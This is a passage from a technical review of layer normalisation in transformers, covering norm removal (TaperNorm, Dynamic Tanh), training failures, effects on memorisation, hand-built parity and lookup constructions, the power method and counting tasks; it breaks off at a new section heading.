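| 30 million | 1.277 | 1.286 (+0.7%) | 1.287 (+0.8%) |

The differences in loss are small but well above the variation between seeds (standard deviation about 0.004 or less). Removing the internal norms from the smallest model raises its loss by 0.03, while tripling its size lowers it by 0.40. Removing the final norm as well adds little to the average loss but makes training less reliable. The 9-million figure for that setting excludes one of the six seeds, whose loss was unusually high.

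The training curves with and without the fade are very similar until near the end, when the gate reaches zero. The faded model's worse performance therefore seems to come from losing the per-token scale. Training for longer after the fade might recover some of the lost performance, since here the gate and the learning rate reach zero together.

Folding the leftover constants into the weights made the 30-million-parameter model generate text 15 to 18 per cent faster. Kanavalau and colleagues also gradually removed the norms from an already trained GPT-2 by fine-tuning it.

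### Dynamic Tanh

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replace each normalisation layer from the start of training. They first plotted the outputs of layer norms against their inputs in trained vision, speech and image-generation transformers. The points lay close to a straight line in early layers but formed an S-shaped curve in many deeper layers.

For any one token, LN's output plotted against its input is a straight line with slope 1/σ. Tokens with extreme entries have a large σ and so a shallow slope, and the lines for many tokens together form an S-shaped curve. About 99 per cent of the points lay in the nearly straight middle of the curve. LN squashed the few extreme entries most; in the vision model, these were beyond about ±50.

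The function tanh has the same shape. It is nearly linear around zero and levels off at 1 and −1. Dynamic Tanh (DyT) applies it to each entry separately:

DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

Each DyT layer learns a single number α, along with the usual gain and bias. With α at 0.5, gain one and bias zero, DyT turns the vector (5, 3, 1, −1) into (0.99, 0.91, 0.46, −0.46). Doubling the input gives (1.00, 1.00, 0.76, −0.76), whereas LN's output would not change.

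During training, α roughly followed the inverse of the standard deviation of the layer's inputs. It therefore partly rescales the inputs as LN does, but with one value for all tokens. Each output entry depends only on the corresponding input entry, which removes the coupling between entries that makes LN awkward for interpretability. However, the nonlinear curve remains and cannot be folded into a weight matrix.

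Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA models (Meta's open language models) with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. The training loss was 1.60 with DyT and 1.59 with RMSNorm at 7 billion parameters, 1.54 and 1.53 at 13 billion, and equal at 34 and 70 billion. The two methods had the same average score on 15 benchmarks at each size.

This parity took some tuning. They added a learned multiplier after the embedding and chose the starting values of α by training each model on 30 billion tokens. The best values were 0.8 for attention layers and 0.2 elsewhere in the 7-billion-parameter model, but fell to 0.2 and 0.05 in the two largest models. In the follow-up paper *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues searched for functions that could beat DyT and proposed one called Derf.

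### When training fails

DyT needs tanh's levelling-off at ±1. When Zhu and colleagues replaced tanh with the identity function but kept α, two vision transformers reached 58.5 and 61.0 per cent accuracy in classifying ImageNet photographs before training diverged. With tanh, the same models reached 80.3 and 82.5 per cent.

Without tanh, a DyT layer only multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds a bias. A faded TaperNorm layer does almost the same, and Kanavalau and colleagues' small language models worked with it. Fading normalisation out may be safer than omitting it from the start, although the DyT and TaperNorm experiments also differ in task, model size and learning rate.

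Lower learning rates can prevent divergence. Zhu and colleagues also tested Fixup and SkipInit, which adjust the initial weights so that activations and gradients start small. Both needed much lower learning rates than LN, and the same mid-sized vision transformer reached 77.2 per cent with Fixup and 74.1 per cent with SkipInit, compared with 82.3 per cent with LN. *When Attention Meets Fast Recurrence* (2021) reports similar sensitivity in language models that combine attention with a recurrent network. Without LN, the models' gradients could suddenly explode unless the learning rate was 0.00025 or lower.

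Some small language models train with neither normalisation nor a bounded substitute. Noa Nabeshima trained one such model, TinyModel (2024), on TinyStories for interpretability research. It has four layers and 44 million parameters. Its sublayers read the residual stream directly, so the tables for its QK and OV circuits need no division by a scale. TinyModel shows that such training can work on simple text, but measuring any loss in performance would require a matching model with layer norm, trained on the same stories.

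Training with DyT can also fail. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (Verma, 2026), two of six DyT runs on Llama-style models of about 89 million parameters got stuck at a training loss of about 7.4. The cause seems to be SwiGLU, a feed-forward design that multiplies two projections of its input together, because all three seeds trained after Verma replaced it with a feed-forward layer without this multiplication. When Verma instead replaced either the position encoding or the sharing of keys and values between heads, two of three seeds still failed.

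In these failed runs, at least half of the inputs to DyT were saturated, which Verma defines as |αx| > 2. In that range, tanh is above 0.96 in absolute value and its slope is below 0.08, so little gradient gets through. LLaMA also uses SwiGLU, yet Zhu and colleagues trained it successfully with DyT. The starting value of α may account for some of this difference. Verma's main runs start α at 2, far above the values Zhu and colleagues chose for LLaMA. Zhu and colleagues also found that larger starting values made vision transformers less stable.

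### Different results on small and large data sets

Verma trained GPT-2-style models with LN and with DyT on samples of Wikipedia text, using three seeds and 5,000 steps for nearly every setting. The table shows how replacing LN with DyT changed the validation loss. Negative numbers mean DyT did better.

| Parameters | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 118 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | −27.3% | +5.9% | +18.8% |
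| 124 million | −9.6% | −12.3% | +12.8% |
| 354 million | +4.3% | −24.1% | +13.4% |
| 1.3 billion | +2.1% | −1.8% | +10.4% |
| 3.78 billion | +1.7% | not run | +27.9% |

On 118 million tokens, DyT was worse at every model size. On smaller samples it sometimes helped a lot, but the most favourable sample size varied by model. A repeat with the 64-million-parameter model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, gave changes of −31.7 per cent on 1 million tokens and +14.6 per cent on 118 million.

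The large gain on 1 million tokens comes from a model that was overfitting badly. Each run processes about 164 million tokens (64 sequences of 512 tokens for 5,000 steps), so the smallest sample passes through the model about 164 times. In one such run, the LN model's training loss fell to 0.12 while its validation loss was 9.34, compared with 10.8 for uniform guessing over the vocabulary. With DyT, the training loss was 2.47 and the validation loss 6.78. DyT clearly limited memorisation, but both models predicted new text poorly. Stopping the LN run early, a standard remedy for overfitting, would probably have closed much of the gap.

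Verma attributes the pattern to saturation, which limits what a model can represent. In the 64-million-parameter model, 49 per cent of DyT's inputs were saturated after training on 1 million tokens and 23 per cent after training on 118 million. This limit would help when memorisation is the main problem and hurt when the model has plenty of data.

Verma tested this account with three controls:

- **HardTanh**, which clips each entry at ±1 and has no smooth curve, changed the loss by −33.4, +9.4 and +25.6 per cent on 1, 10 and 118 million tokens. The sign changes at the same place as with DyT, so the smooth shape of tanh isn't responsible.
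- **Dropout**, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training to reduce overfitting, made the LN model worse on 118 million tokens. At a rate of 0.5 its loss was 4.30, close to DyT's 4.31. At 0.1 it was 3.68, compared with 3.63 for no dropout.
- **The starting value of α** also mattered. On 118 million tokens, raising it from 0.5 to 3 cut DyT's penalty from 42.0 to 15.5 per cent.

HardTanh is the most informative of these controls. The dropout result shows that DyT raises the loss about as much as very heavy dropout does, but any intervention that raises the loss by an adjustable amount could match DyT's loss at some setting, whatever its mechanism.

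The α result is harder to interpret because Verma treats a larger α as a weaker bound, but for fixed inputs a larger α pushes more entries onto the flat part of tanh. The inputs can adapt during training, so the runs with a small α may still have ended up more saturated, but the losses alone do not establish this.

Saturation is also a poor guide to choosing DyT across model sizes. Verma proposes using DyT when more than 43 per cent of inputs are saturated early in training. This rule classifies 9 of 12 GPT-2 settings correctly, but accuracy drops to 50 per cent when the threshold is set on some model sizes and tested on another. At 3.78 billion parameters and 118 million tokens, DyT did much worse than LN even though 80 per cent of inputs were saturated.

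### Slower learning

DyT does worse than LN on the large sample partly because it learns more slowly. At 64 million parameters, the LN model reached a validation loss of 4.41 after 2,000 steps, while DyT needed 5,000 steps to reach 4.31. When Verma doubled the run to 10,000 steps, DyT improved to 3.75 and LN to 3.39, and the gap shrank from 18.8 to about 11 per cent.

The DyT model still differed from an earlier checkpoint of the LN model with nearly the same validation loss. Verma compared their activations using effective rank, a measure of how many directions a set of vectors spreads over. It was 296 for the LN model at step 2,000 and 198 for the DyT model at the end of its run, so the DyT model's internal representations were less varied.

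The slow start may help to explain why these results differ from the parity in Zhu and colleagues' LLaMA models. Verma's experiments are compute-limited, with at most 1.84 training tokens per parameter, while a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed computing budget is to use about 20. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model had about 29 tokens per parameter, but the 70-billion model had only 2.9 and still matched RMSNorm, so data per parameter cannot explain the whole difference.

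The runs differ far more in length. Each LLaMA model processed 200 billion tokens, over a thousand times as many as each of Verma's standard runs, so DyT had much more time to catch up. Zhu and colleagues also tuned the starting α for each model. No experiment here trains the same small model across the range from Verma's run lengths to theirs, so we don't know how much each factor contributed. Verma's results are more relevant to someone training a small model for a short run, and they favour keeping LN unless the data set is tiny.

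### Layer norm and memorisation

*When Attention Meets Fast Recurrence* reports an effect of LN on generalisation in models without DyT. A 108-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia text learned faster and reached a lower training loss with LN, but its loss on held-out text was higher than without LN. Tuning the dropout rate did not remove this difference in held-out loss. A 41-million-parameter model did slightly better on held-out text with LN, although the gap between its training and held-out losses was still wider than without LN.

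*Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) tests memorisation more directly, by training image classifiers on data with deliberately wrong labels. Convolutional networks with LN memorised more of the wrong labels than networks without normalisation, at every proportion of wrong labels tested. Vision transformers with LN also fitted such data very well. These results are not surprising, because easier optimisation helps a network fit errors as well as real patterns.

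In *Impact of Layer Norm on Memorization and Generalization in Transformers*, Singhal and Kim (2025) use "LN removal" to mean removing only the learned gain and bias, leaving the normalisation itself in place. They trained seven pre-LN and six post-LN models on text and image classification after changing some labels at random. They counted how often each model gave the wrong label it had trained on, the original correct label, or some other label.

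In post-LN models such as BERT, removing layer norm's gain and bias barely changed test accuracy. The models memorised fewer wrong labels and often gave the correct ones instead. In pre-LN models such as GPT-2 and Qwen2, test accuracy fell, and the models still memorised the wrong labels or gave random ones. Removing the parameters from early layers had the largest effect in both groups.

The pre-LN result is puzzling because a pre-LN model's gain and bias can be folded into the next layer's weights and bias, so removing them should not reduce what the model can compute. Xu and colleagues had also found that models usually did as well or better without them. Singhal and Kim say their result contradicts the suggestion that the gain and bias encourage overfitting in pre-LN models. But the two studies may not be comparable. If Singhal and Kim started from pretrained models, as seems likely from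 their small data sets, then removing a gain that the other weights had adapted to would cause damage that would not occur in a model trained without the gain from the start.

Their explanation compares two gradients at the input of each layer norm, one for test examples and one for mislabelled training examples. The ratio of the first to the second is much higher in pre-LN models, so they conclude that LN mainly supports learning in those models. But a model that has memorised a label predicts it with near certainty, which makes the gradient for that example close to zero, a fact their own proof uses. The gradient would be this small whatever LN contributed to the memorising.

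The comparison between placements has other weaknesses. All six post-LN models are text encoders, while the pre-LN group includes three vision transformers and several text generators, so architecture and task vary along with the placement of LN. The number of changed labels may also be very small. The main text describes changing 1 per cent of the training labels, but the appendix describes changing 1 per cent of the labels in a single class. For the news data set, which has 4,686 training texts in six classes, the procedure in the appendix would change only about eight labels if the classes are similar in size.

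## Computations that layer norm makes possible

Layer norm makes training easier, and because it is nonlinear, a network can also use it to compute. Much of the theory consists of networks with weights chosen by hand, which show that some setting of the weights performs a computation but not whether gradient descent would find that setting.

### Equal attention and keys that no query can reach

Brody and colleagues argue that centring and scaling each help the attention layer that follows. They use "key" for the normalised vector of a token that a head might attend to, and "query" for the attending token's vector after multiplication by W_QK.

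Centring helps a head attend equally to every token. All centred keys are perpendicular to the all-ones vector, so a query along that vector has a score of zero with every key. The softmax then gives all tokens equal weight.

Equal attention helps a model find the most common token in a sequence. For the sequence a, a, b, b, b, c, c, an equal average mixes a, b and c in the ratio 2:3:2, so the model only has to pick the largest share. Brody and colleagues trained a one-layer encoder with one head and eight-entry vectors on this task, using ten random seeds. They compared ordinary LN with a version that does not subtract the mean. Both versions learned the task, but the one that does not subtract the mean took three times as many steps. With ordinary LN, the queries turned towards the all-ones direction during training, as the argument predicts.

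However, a head can attend equally without built-in centring. Its query weights can all be zero, which makes every score zero, or a weight matrix can do the centring. Built-in centring therefore made it easier, in this experiment, to find a solution that the model could already represent.

The argument for scaling is about keys that can never have the highest score. Suppose four tokens have two-dimensional keys:

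- A = (4, 0)
- B = (0, 4)
- C = (−2, −2)
- D = (1, 1)

The key D lies inside the triangle formed by the keys A, B and C, and equals ⅜A + ⅜B + ¼C. A score is the dot product of a query and a key, so for any query, D's score is the same weighted average of the other three scores. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so D can never score higher than all three. Even the query (1, 1), which points in D's direction, gives D a score of 2 and A and B scores of 4 each. The same is true in any number of dimensions for a key inside the convex hull of the others, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them.

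In two dimensions, RMSNorm scales each key to length √2, so the keys become A = (1.41, 0), B = (0, 1.41), C = (−1, −1) and D = (1, 1). The query (1, 1) now gives D a score of 2 and gives A and B only 1.41. When all keys have the same length, a query pointing in the direction of one key always gives that key the highest score, unless another key has the same direction.

Brody and colleagues tested this on a four-layer GPT-2-style model with eight-entry vectors, trained on Wikipedia for 50,000 steps. Without scaling, 51 per cent of the keys in the first layer and 32 to 37 per cent in the other layers were unreachable, meaning that no query could rank them first. With scaling, none were. The model with scaling also had lower training and test losses, but scaling affects gradients too, so the unreachable keys may not explain the difference.

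The effect probably matters less in larger models. Brody and colleagues observed it mainly in small ones, and note that a vector with many entries is less likely to fall inside the convex hull of the others. The guarantee also assumes that the query can point in any direction, but in a typical head, queries have far fewer entries than the residual stream. Only the part of each key projected into this smaller space affects the score, and the projected keys no longer have equal lengths.

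### Hahn's limit

Attention takes averages, so a single token usually has less influence in a longer input. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that changing one symbol in an input of length n changes the final vector at another position by at most C/n, where C depends on the weights but not on n.

To see why, suppose all the attention scores lie between −M and M. No attention weight can then exceed e^(2M)/n, so changing one token has little effect on the average. Hahn also assumes that every operation on a single token's vector is Lipschitz continuous, meaning it multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor. The small change therefore stays small through all the layers.

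This is a problem for parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any bit reverses the right answer, but on long strings it hardly changes the model's output. The model could still classify every long string correctly, but only with probabilities close to one half. Hahn proves that its cross-entropy on a parity task approaches that of guessing as the strings get longer.

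Layer norm without ε violates the Lipschitz assumption. It turns (δ, −δ) into (1, −1) and (−δ, δ) into (−1, 1), however small δ is, so it magnifies the distance between the two inputs by a factor of 1/δ. With ε, the magnification is at most 1/√ε, which is about 316 when ε is 0.00001.

### A transformer that computes parity

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) use this magnification in a transformer with hand-chosen weights. They first built a two-layer encoder without LN that computes parity for strings of any length. The encoder produces its answer at a special token at position 0. Let n be the number of tokens, including this one, and k the number of 1s. For the string 11010, n is 6 and k is 3.

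1. **Counting.** A head in the first layer attends equally to all the tokens and writes k/n and 1/n into every token's vector. In the example these are 3/6 and 1/6.
2. **Marking position k.** Each token's position vector contains i/n, where i is its position. The first feed-forward layer compares this with k/n and writes 1/n at position k and zero everywhere else. In the example, position 3 receives 1/6.
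3. **Checking whether k is odd.** In the second layer, the special token reads the mark with two heads. One head attends more to odd positions and adds what it reads, while the other attends more to even positions and subtracts.

The feed-forward layer can make the mark with three ReLU neurons, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise:

mark(i) = [ max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1) ] / n

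When n is even, the two heads together produce

s = ± 2 tanh(c) / n²

where c sets how strongly the heads prefer odd or even positions. The sign is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even. With c = 1, the first head in the example adds 0.049 and the second subtracts 0.007, which leaves 0.042. A sigmoid function turns this into a probability of 0.511 that the number of 1s is odd. The formula for odd n is more complicated, but the sign is still right.

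Chiang and Cholak implemented the network, and it classified strings of up to 1,000 bits perfectly. But at n = 1,000, s is about 0.0000015, so the probability differs from one half by less than one part in a million.

They then added LN in the post-LN position. To stop centring from interfering, they extended each vector x to (x, −x), which always has mean zero. LN then only rescales the vectors, and because the feed-forward layers have no biases, rescaling does not change the sign of the answer. An extra layer clears every entry except s and −s, and LN turns the result into

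LN(s, −s, 0, …, 0) = (±√(d/2), ∓√(d/2), 0, …, 0)

The extended vectors have 18 entries, so the first entry becomes 3 or −3 regardless of the size of s. A large enough output weight then makes the model as confident as desired.

With ε included, the first entry becomes s/√(2s²/18 + ε). If we ignore the rescaling in earlier layers and set ε to 0.00001, this is about 2.5 for n = 10 but only 0.0005 for n = 1,000. LN no longer restores the signal once s is much smaller than √ε.

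Chiang and Cholak measured the cross-entropy of each version on 1,000 random strings of each length. Without LN, the cross-entropy quickly approached 1 bit per string (0.69 in the natural-logarithm units used earlier), the same as random guessing. With LN and a positive ε, it was lower but still rose towards 1 bit as the strings grew. With LN and ε set to zero, it did not depend on length. Practical implementations use a positive ε, so Hahn's limit still applies to them.

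Multiplying the attention scores by log n is another way around the limit. Chiang and Cholak tested this on an easier task, deciding whether a string starts with 1, where a head has to concentrate on one token. Ordinary transformers with LN trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing on strings of length 1,000. With the scaled scores, the models reached perfect accuracy at length 1,000 for every training length they tried.

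### Why parity is hard to learn

Chiang and Cholak also tried to train transformers with LN on parity, but training failed with every setting they used. Their hand-built solution suggests a reason. One of its weights controls the count k/n and should equal 1. If the weight is 1.01, the model counts 100 ones as 101 and gives the opposite answer. As the weight varies around 1, the cross-entropy oscillates so rapidly that gradient descent would struggle to find the correct value.

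Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that the difficulty is not specific to this construction. They use average sensitivity, the average number of bits in a string that would change the answer if flipped. It is n for parity, about √n for deciding whether most bits are 1s, and 1 for reading the first bit. For a function f with average sensitivity as(f), they prove that

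C · E[Blowup²] ≥ as(f) / √(n log n) − H/n

Here C depends on the size of the weights and H is the number of heads. Blowup measures how much LN magnifies small differences. It is the product, over the layers, of one plus the largest 1/σ of any token. For parity, the right-hand side grows almost as fast as √n, so longer strings need larger weights or more magnification. For the other two tasks, the bound requires no such growth on average.

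Large magnification makes the model fragile. When σ is close to zero, a small change in the weights can change 1/σ greatly. Hahn and Rofin's second theorem shows that if a transformer that is wide compared with its depth computes parity, even a tiny random change to its weights substantially changes its outputs on long enough strings. With answers coded as 1 and −1, the mean squared change is at least about 1. Parity solutions therefore lie in very sharp minima of the loss. Multiplying the attention scores by log n, at least in the first layer, does not remove this problem.

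The theorem describes the shape of the loss around a solution for very long inputs, so it does not rule out learning parity at a particular length. Hahn and Rofin trained encoders on parity at fixed lengths from 4 to 30, although they discarded runs that failed to converge. As the theory predicts, the parity solutions became sharper as length increased, while solutions for less sensitive functions were orders of magnitude flatter and changed little. Hahn and Rofin used learned position vectors, whereas Chiang and Cholak's unsuccessful runs used fixed ones, which may explain some of the difference in results.

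Hahn and Rofin tracked 39 successful training runs on inputs of length 25. Sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero, and LN's magnification rose slightly but suddenly. Weight decay then shrank the weights, and the magnification grew exponentially, as the trade-off in the first theorem predicts. LN therefore helped these models represent parity, but small changes to the weights could break the solution they learned.

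The difficulty largely disappears when the model writes out intermediate answers. If it gives the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, each answer depends only on the previous answer and the next bit. With this method, sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

### Cancelling a common factor

In the parity construction LN keeps only the sign of s, but it can also preserve a ratio. Attention often produces quantities divided by the number of tokens so far, such as x/i and 1/i. LN can remove the common factor 1/i. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer components, describes this technique as the layer-norm hash. With ε at zero,

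LN(x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) = √(2/(x² + 1)) · (x, 1, −x, −1)

The right-hand side does not contain i, so for x = 3 the output is (1.34, 0.45, −1.34, −0.45) whether the head averaged over 12 tokens or 1,200.

Theorists use the hash to look up a token by its position. If the query contains the hash of the desired position and each key contains the hash of its own position, their dot product is largest where the positions match. One construction uses this to simulate the tape of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, by looking up the last value written to a given position.

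In an ordinary pre-LN model, however, LN normalises the whole residual stream, so unrelated entries would change the scale of the hash. *The Transformer Cookbook* therefore adds a linear map before the normalisation to remove those entries. The lookup also becomes less reliable at higher positions. A query for position 1 scores that position 0.21 higher than position 2, but a query for position 10 scores that position only 0.00016 higher than position 11. Softmax attention would weight positions 10 and 11 almost equally unless the model multiplied the scores by a very large number.

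*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, warns that LN can drastically change what a transformer can express, depending on how theorists model it. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) notes that if each number has a fixed number of bits, a feed-forward layer could reproduce LN with a finite lookup table. Under that assumption LN adds no new functions, although the table could be impractically large.

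### Learning the power method

The power method finds the leading principal component of a set of data vectors, which is the direction in which their squared projections have the largest sum. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix S = XXᵀ, where the columns of X are the data vectors, and divides the result by its length.

Suppose S triples the first coordinate of a vector and leaves the second unchanged, and each step applies S and then rescales the result to unit length. Starting from (0.71, 0.71), the first step gives (0.95, 0.32) and the second gives (0.99, 0.11). Each step divides the ratio of the second coordinate to the first by three, so the vector turns towards (1, 0), the principal component.

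Wu, Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method*, study a transformer that applies the same attention layer L times. Its input contains the data vectors and a random starting vector a of length one. After each pass, it divides every token's vector by its length, which is the same as RMSNorm up to a constant factor. They prove that, throughout training, each pass has the form

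a ← (I + ρS)a / ‖(I + ρS)a‖

The residual connection contributes the identity matrix I, and ρ is a learned number. As ρ grows, the contribution of I becomes negligible and each pass approaches one step of the power method.

Wu and colleagues' main theorem covers training this loop to output a principal component without specifying the power method. Under gradient descent, ρ grows in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, and the loop converges to exactly L steps of the power method. The loss does not reach zero because L steps only approximate the principal component.

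They also compare single layers with and without normalisation, training each to imitate one step of the power method. With normalisation, the loss approaches zero. Without it, ρ settles at a finite value and the loss stays above zero, whether the target is Sa or Sa divided by its length.

This slows the algorithm when the trained layer runs in a loop. If λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of S and λ₂ the next largest distinct one, the power method multiplies the error by about λ₂/λ₁ at each step, while the layer without normalisation multiplies it by (1 + ρλ₂)/(1 + ρλ₁). In the example above, with ρ = 1, each step leaves half the error instead of a third.

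These proofs require strong assumptions:

- The attention is linear, with no softmax, and the model has no feed-forward layers or centring.
- The data vectors have length one, and rotating them does not change their distribution. The smallest eigenvalue of S must also not be too close to zero too often.
- Gradient descent uses the exact average gradient over all possible data, with a sufficiently small learning rate for the loop and for the layer without normalisation.
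- Training starts with every weight at zero except for one block, which is the identity matrix.

Wu and colleagues also ran experiments with stochastic gradient descent on 10,000 sampled data sets, each with 32 vectors of 16 entries. Consistent with the theory, the loss came close to zero with normalisation but levelled off above zero without it.

The starting weights matter more than the comparison suggests. Without normalisation, the layer's output for the starting vector is

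a + V₁SW₁a + V₂a(aᵀW₂a)

where V₁, V₂, W₁ and W₂ are blocks of its weight matrices. If V₁, W₁ and W₂ are identity matrices and V₂ is minus the identity, the output is a + Sa − a = Sa, because a has length one. The layer can therefore represent one exact unnormalised step. But training starts with V₂ and W₂ at zero. The gradient of each is proportional to the other, so both stay at zero and gradient descent never finds this solution. A different starting point might allow it to do so.

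The layer still needs normalisation to compute the other target, Sa divided by its length. Without normalisation, the layer can only add and multiply, so no choice of weights makes it divide by a length that varies with the input. The solution for Sa also works for only one pass, because the next pass would usually start from a vector whose length is no longer one.

### Layer norm as the only nonlinear step

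A stack of linear layers can only compute a linear function, so neural networks need a nonlinear step somewhere. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that layer norm can provide it. The paper's simplest example is exclusive or (XOR), the parity of two bits. No straight line separates the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) from (0, 1) and (1, 0), but one normalisation is enough to do so.

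A linear layer rotates the points by 45 degrees, which makes the first coordinate 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 0.71 or −0.71 for (1, 0) and (0, 1). It also sets every second coordinate to 0.5. Scaling each point to length one changes the second coordinate to 1 for the first pair and 0.58 for the second, so a threshold between these values computes XOR. Full LN can do the same with three neurons, because centring removes one dimension.

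Ni and colleagues prove that a network of linear layers and LN, with only three neurons per layer, can assign any labels to any m distinct points by repeating steps like these. Each normalisation brings together two points with the same label, so the number of layers grows in proportion to m. The weights are again chosen rather than learned, and such a deep, narrow network would probably be very hard to train.

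Winsor (2022), in Conjecture's *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, a post from an AI safety company, describes two basic operations that a linear layer and a normalisation can perform together. For points (x, y) on a circle of radius one, they are:

- **Stretching**, which multiplies x by a number before normalising. With a factor of 5, the point (0.6, 0.8) becomes (3, 0.8) and then (0.97, 0.26). Most first coordinates end up near 1 or −1, so this is roughly a sign function. It could turn a continuous temperature into "hot" or "cold".
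- **Folding**, which adds a number to x before normalising. Adding 2 sends both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0), while (0, 1) goes to (0.89, 0.45). This resembles an absolute value, and it could separate extreme temperatures of either kind from ordinary ones.

Winsor also used gradient descent to train small networks with normalisation as their only nonlinear step. A network with three neurons per layer and two normalisations learned to separate two interlocking spirals. A deeper one almost separated two classes on a sphere divided into eight regions with alternating labels. The loss often stayed level for a while and then fell suddenly. Networks of this kind can also learn to classify handwritten digits.

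These operations are strong in two or three dimensions because a single coordinate has a large effect on the vector's length. In a transformer's residual stream, many features contribute to the length. If one feature accounts for 1 per cent of the squared length and is perpendicular to the rest, doubling it increases the length by only about 1.5 per cent. LN then acts almost like division by a constant, so stretching and folding have little effect unless a feature is large compared with the rest of the stream.

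## Counting and other tasks that layer norm makes harder

Because layer norm discards a vector's length, it can also erase information that a task needs. If a model represents the number n as n times a fixed vector, a layer that reads only the normalised vector cannot tell 1, 2 and 10 apart. Many tasks don't depend on length in this way, and *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) even finds that LN improves performance on longer sequences when the task is to retrieve an item. Counting is different because the answer is an absolute quantity. (The next section covers a possible accuracy ceiling in sorting.)

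### Counting colours in a grid

In *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*, Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023) tested whether one-layer encoders can count the cells of each colour in a grid. The model receives a ten-entry vector for each cell, with a 1 in the position of the cell's colour and zeros elsewhere. For each cell, it must output the number of cells with that colour. If the second entry stands for blue and the grid has five blue cells, the correct output for each blue cell is (0, 5, 0, …, 0). The target for black, the background colour, is always zero.

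They trained on random grids from 1×1 to 6×6 and tested on grids up to 20×20, rounding the outputs to whole numbers. The table gives the percentage correct. The last three models have no softmax, and their feed-forward layer is a single linear layer.

| Grid | Standard encoder | No LN or softmax | LN in attention sublayer only | LN in feed-forward sublayer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 32.48 | 100 | 99.97 | 97.49 |
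| 8×8 | 25.10 | 100 | 98.52 | 75.49 |
| 10×10 | 25.39 | 100 | 80.86 | 40.52 |
| 12×12 | 27.37 | 100 | 45.99 | 27.98 |
| 15×15 | 31.12 | 100 | 30.17 | 28.30 |
| 20×20 | 30.76 | 100 | 33.79 | 34.11 |

The standard encoder fails even on the grid sizes it trained on. The model without LN or softmax makes no mistakes on grids up to 100×100. In this model, each cell gives a weight of about 0.23 to every cell of its own colour, including itself, and about zero to the rest. The weights therefore add up to 0.69 for three matching cells and 1.15 for five, and the linear layer divides by 0.23 to recover the count.

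This method doesn't work with softmax, which makes the attention weights add up to 1. If three cells match, each gets a weight of 1/3, and if five match, each gets 1/5, so the sum is 1 in both cases.

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem goes beyond this one method. Softmax attention averages, so without position information it gives the same output for a sequence and for two copies of that sequence joined together, although every count has doubled. Ouellette and colleagues describe tokens that contain only a colour, so a 2×2 grid and a 4×4 grid made from four copies of it would produce the same outputs, with or without LN. The standard encoder's failure on small grids is therefore not evidence against LN.

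Ouellette and colleagues did not train a model with softmax but no LN. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, trained such models on a similar task, with sequences of ten tokens from an alphabet of 32. Without softmax, a feed-forward layer with one hidden neuron was enough, provided the embeddings had at least 32 entries. With softmax, accuracy came close to 100 per cent only when the hidden layer was also about as wide as the alphabet. (Every sequence had ten tokens, so the proportion of matching tokens determined the count.)

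When a special token was added at the start of each sequence, one or two hidden neurons were enough again, even with softmax. This token provides a fixed reference, because its share of the attention depends on how many other tokens match.

The runs that add layer norm back isolate its effect, since neither uses softmax. Layer norm does little harm on 6×6 grids but prevents the models from generalising to much larger ones. The failing models all score about 30 per cent. A model may be able to score roughly that without counting, perhaps because the answer for black cells is always zero.

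### How the models worked around layer norm

In the feed-forward run, LN comes last, so its output is the prediction. If the feed-forward layer produced the correct answer (0, 5, 0, …, 0), LN without gain and bias would turn it into (−0.33, 3, −0.33, …, −0.33), the same output it would give for (0, 50, 0, …, 0). The feed-forward layer therefore has to produce something else.

On 12×12 grids, predictions were usually right when the input vector to layer norm had a standard deviation close to 0.001, and usually wrong when it was higher. Ouellette and colleagues conclude that the model learned to keep the standard deviation nearly constant, so that the learned gain could cancel layer norm's division by it. This stopped working for counts outside the training range.

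A simpler possible explanation is the constant ε. If ε was 0.00001, a common default, its square root is 0.0032. LN then divides a vector with standard deviation 0.001 by 0.0033, and nearly all of that divisor comes from ε. LN therefore multiplies vectors this small by an almost fixed number, which preserves the count. Larger counts produce larger vectors, and at a standard deviation of 0.003 the divisor rises to 0.0044, which makes the output about a quarter too small. Retraining with a much smaller ε would help decide between the two explanations.

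Ouellette and colleagues also trained feed-forward networks to copy their input, a vector of five random numbers. The numbers lay between −0.5 and 0.5 in training and between −1 and 1 in testing.

| | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Without LN | 0.00000008 | 0.00008 |
| With LN after the output | 0.0174 | 0.1147 |

These figures are mean squared errors, and always answering zero would give 0.083 in training and 0.333 in the test. LN clearly increases the error, but most of the training error probably comes from centring rather than from division by the scale. Centring removes one direction in five, so the training error must be at least a fifth of 0.083, or 0.0167, which is close to the observed 0.0174.

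On the test range this minimum rises to 0.067, so only the remaining 0.048 of the test loss reflects poor generalisation. RMSNorm would not have this minimum. The counting models can also avoid it because Black's target is always zero. If the gain on that entry is zero, the entry can take whatever value keeps the mean at zero before the gain is applied.

### A count as an angle

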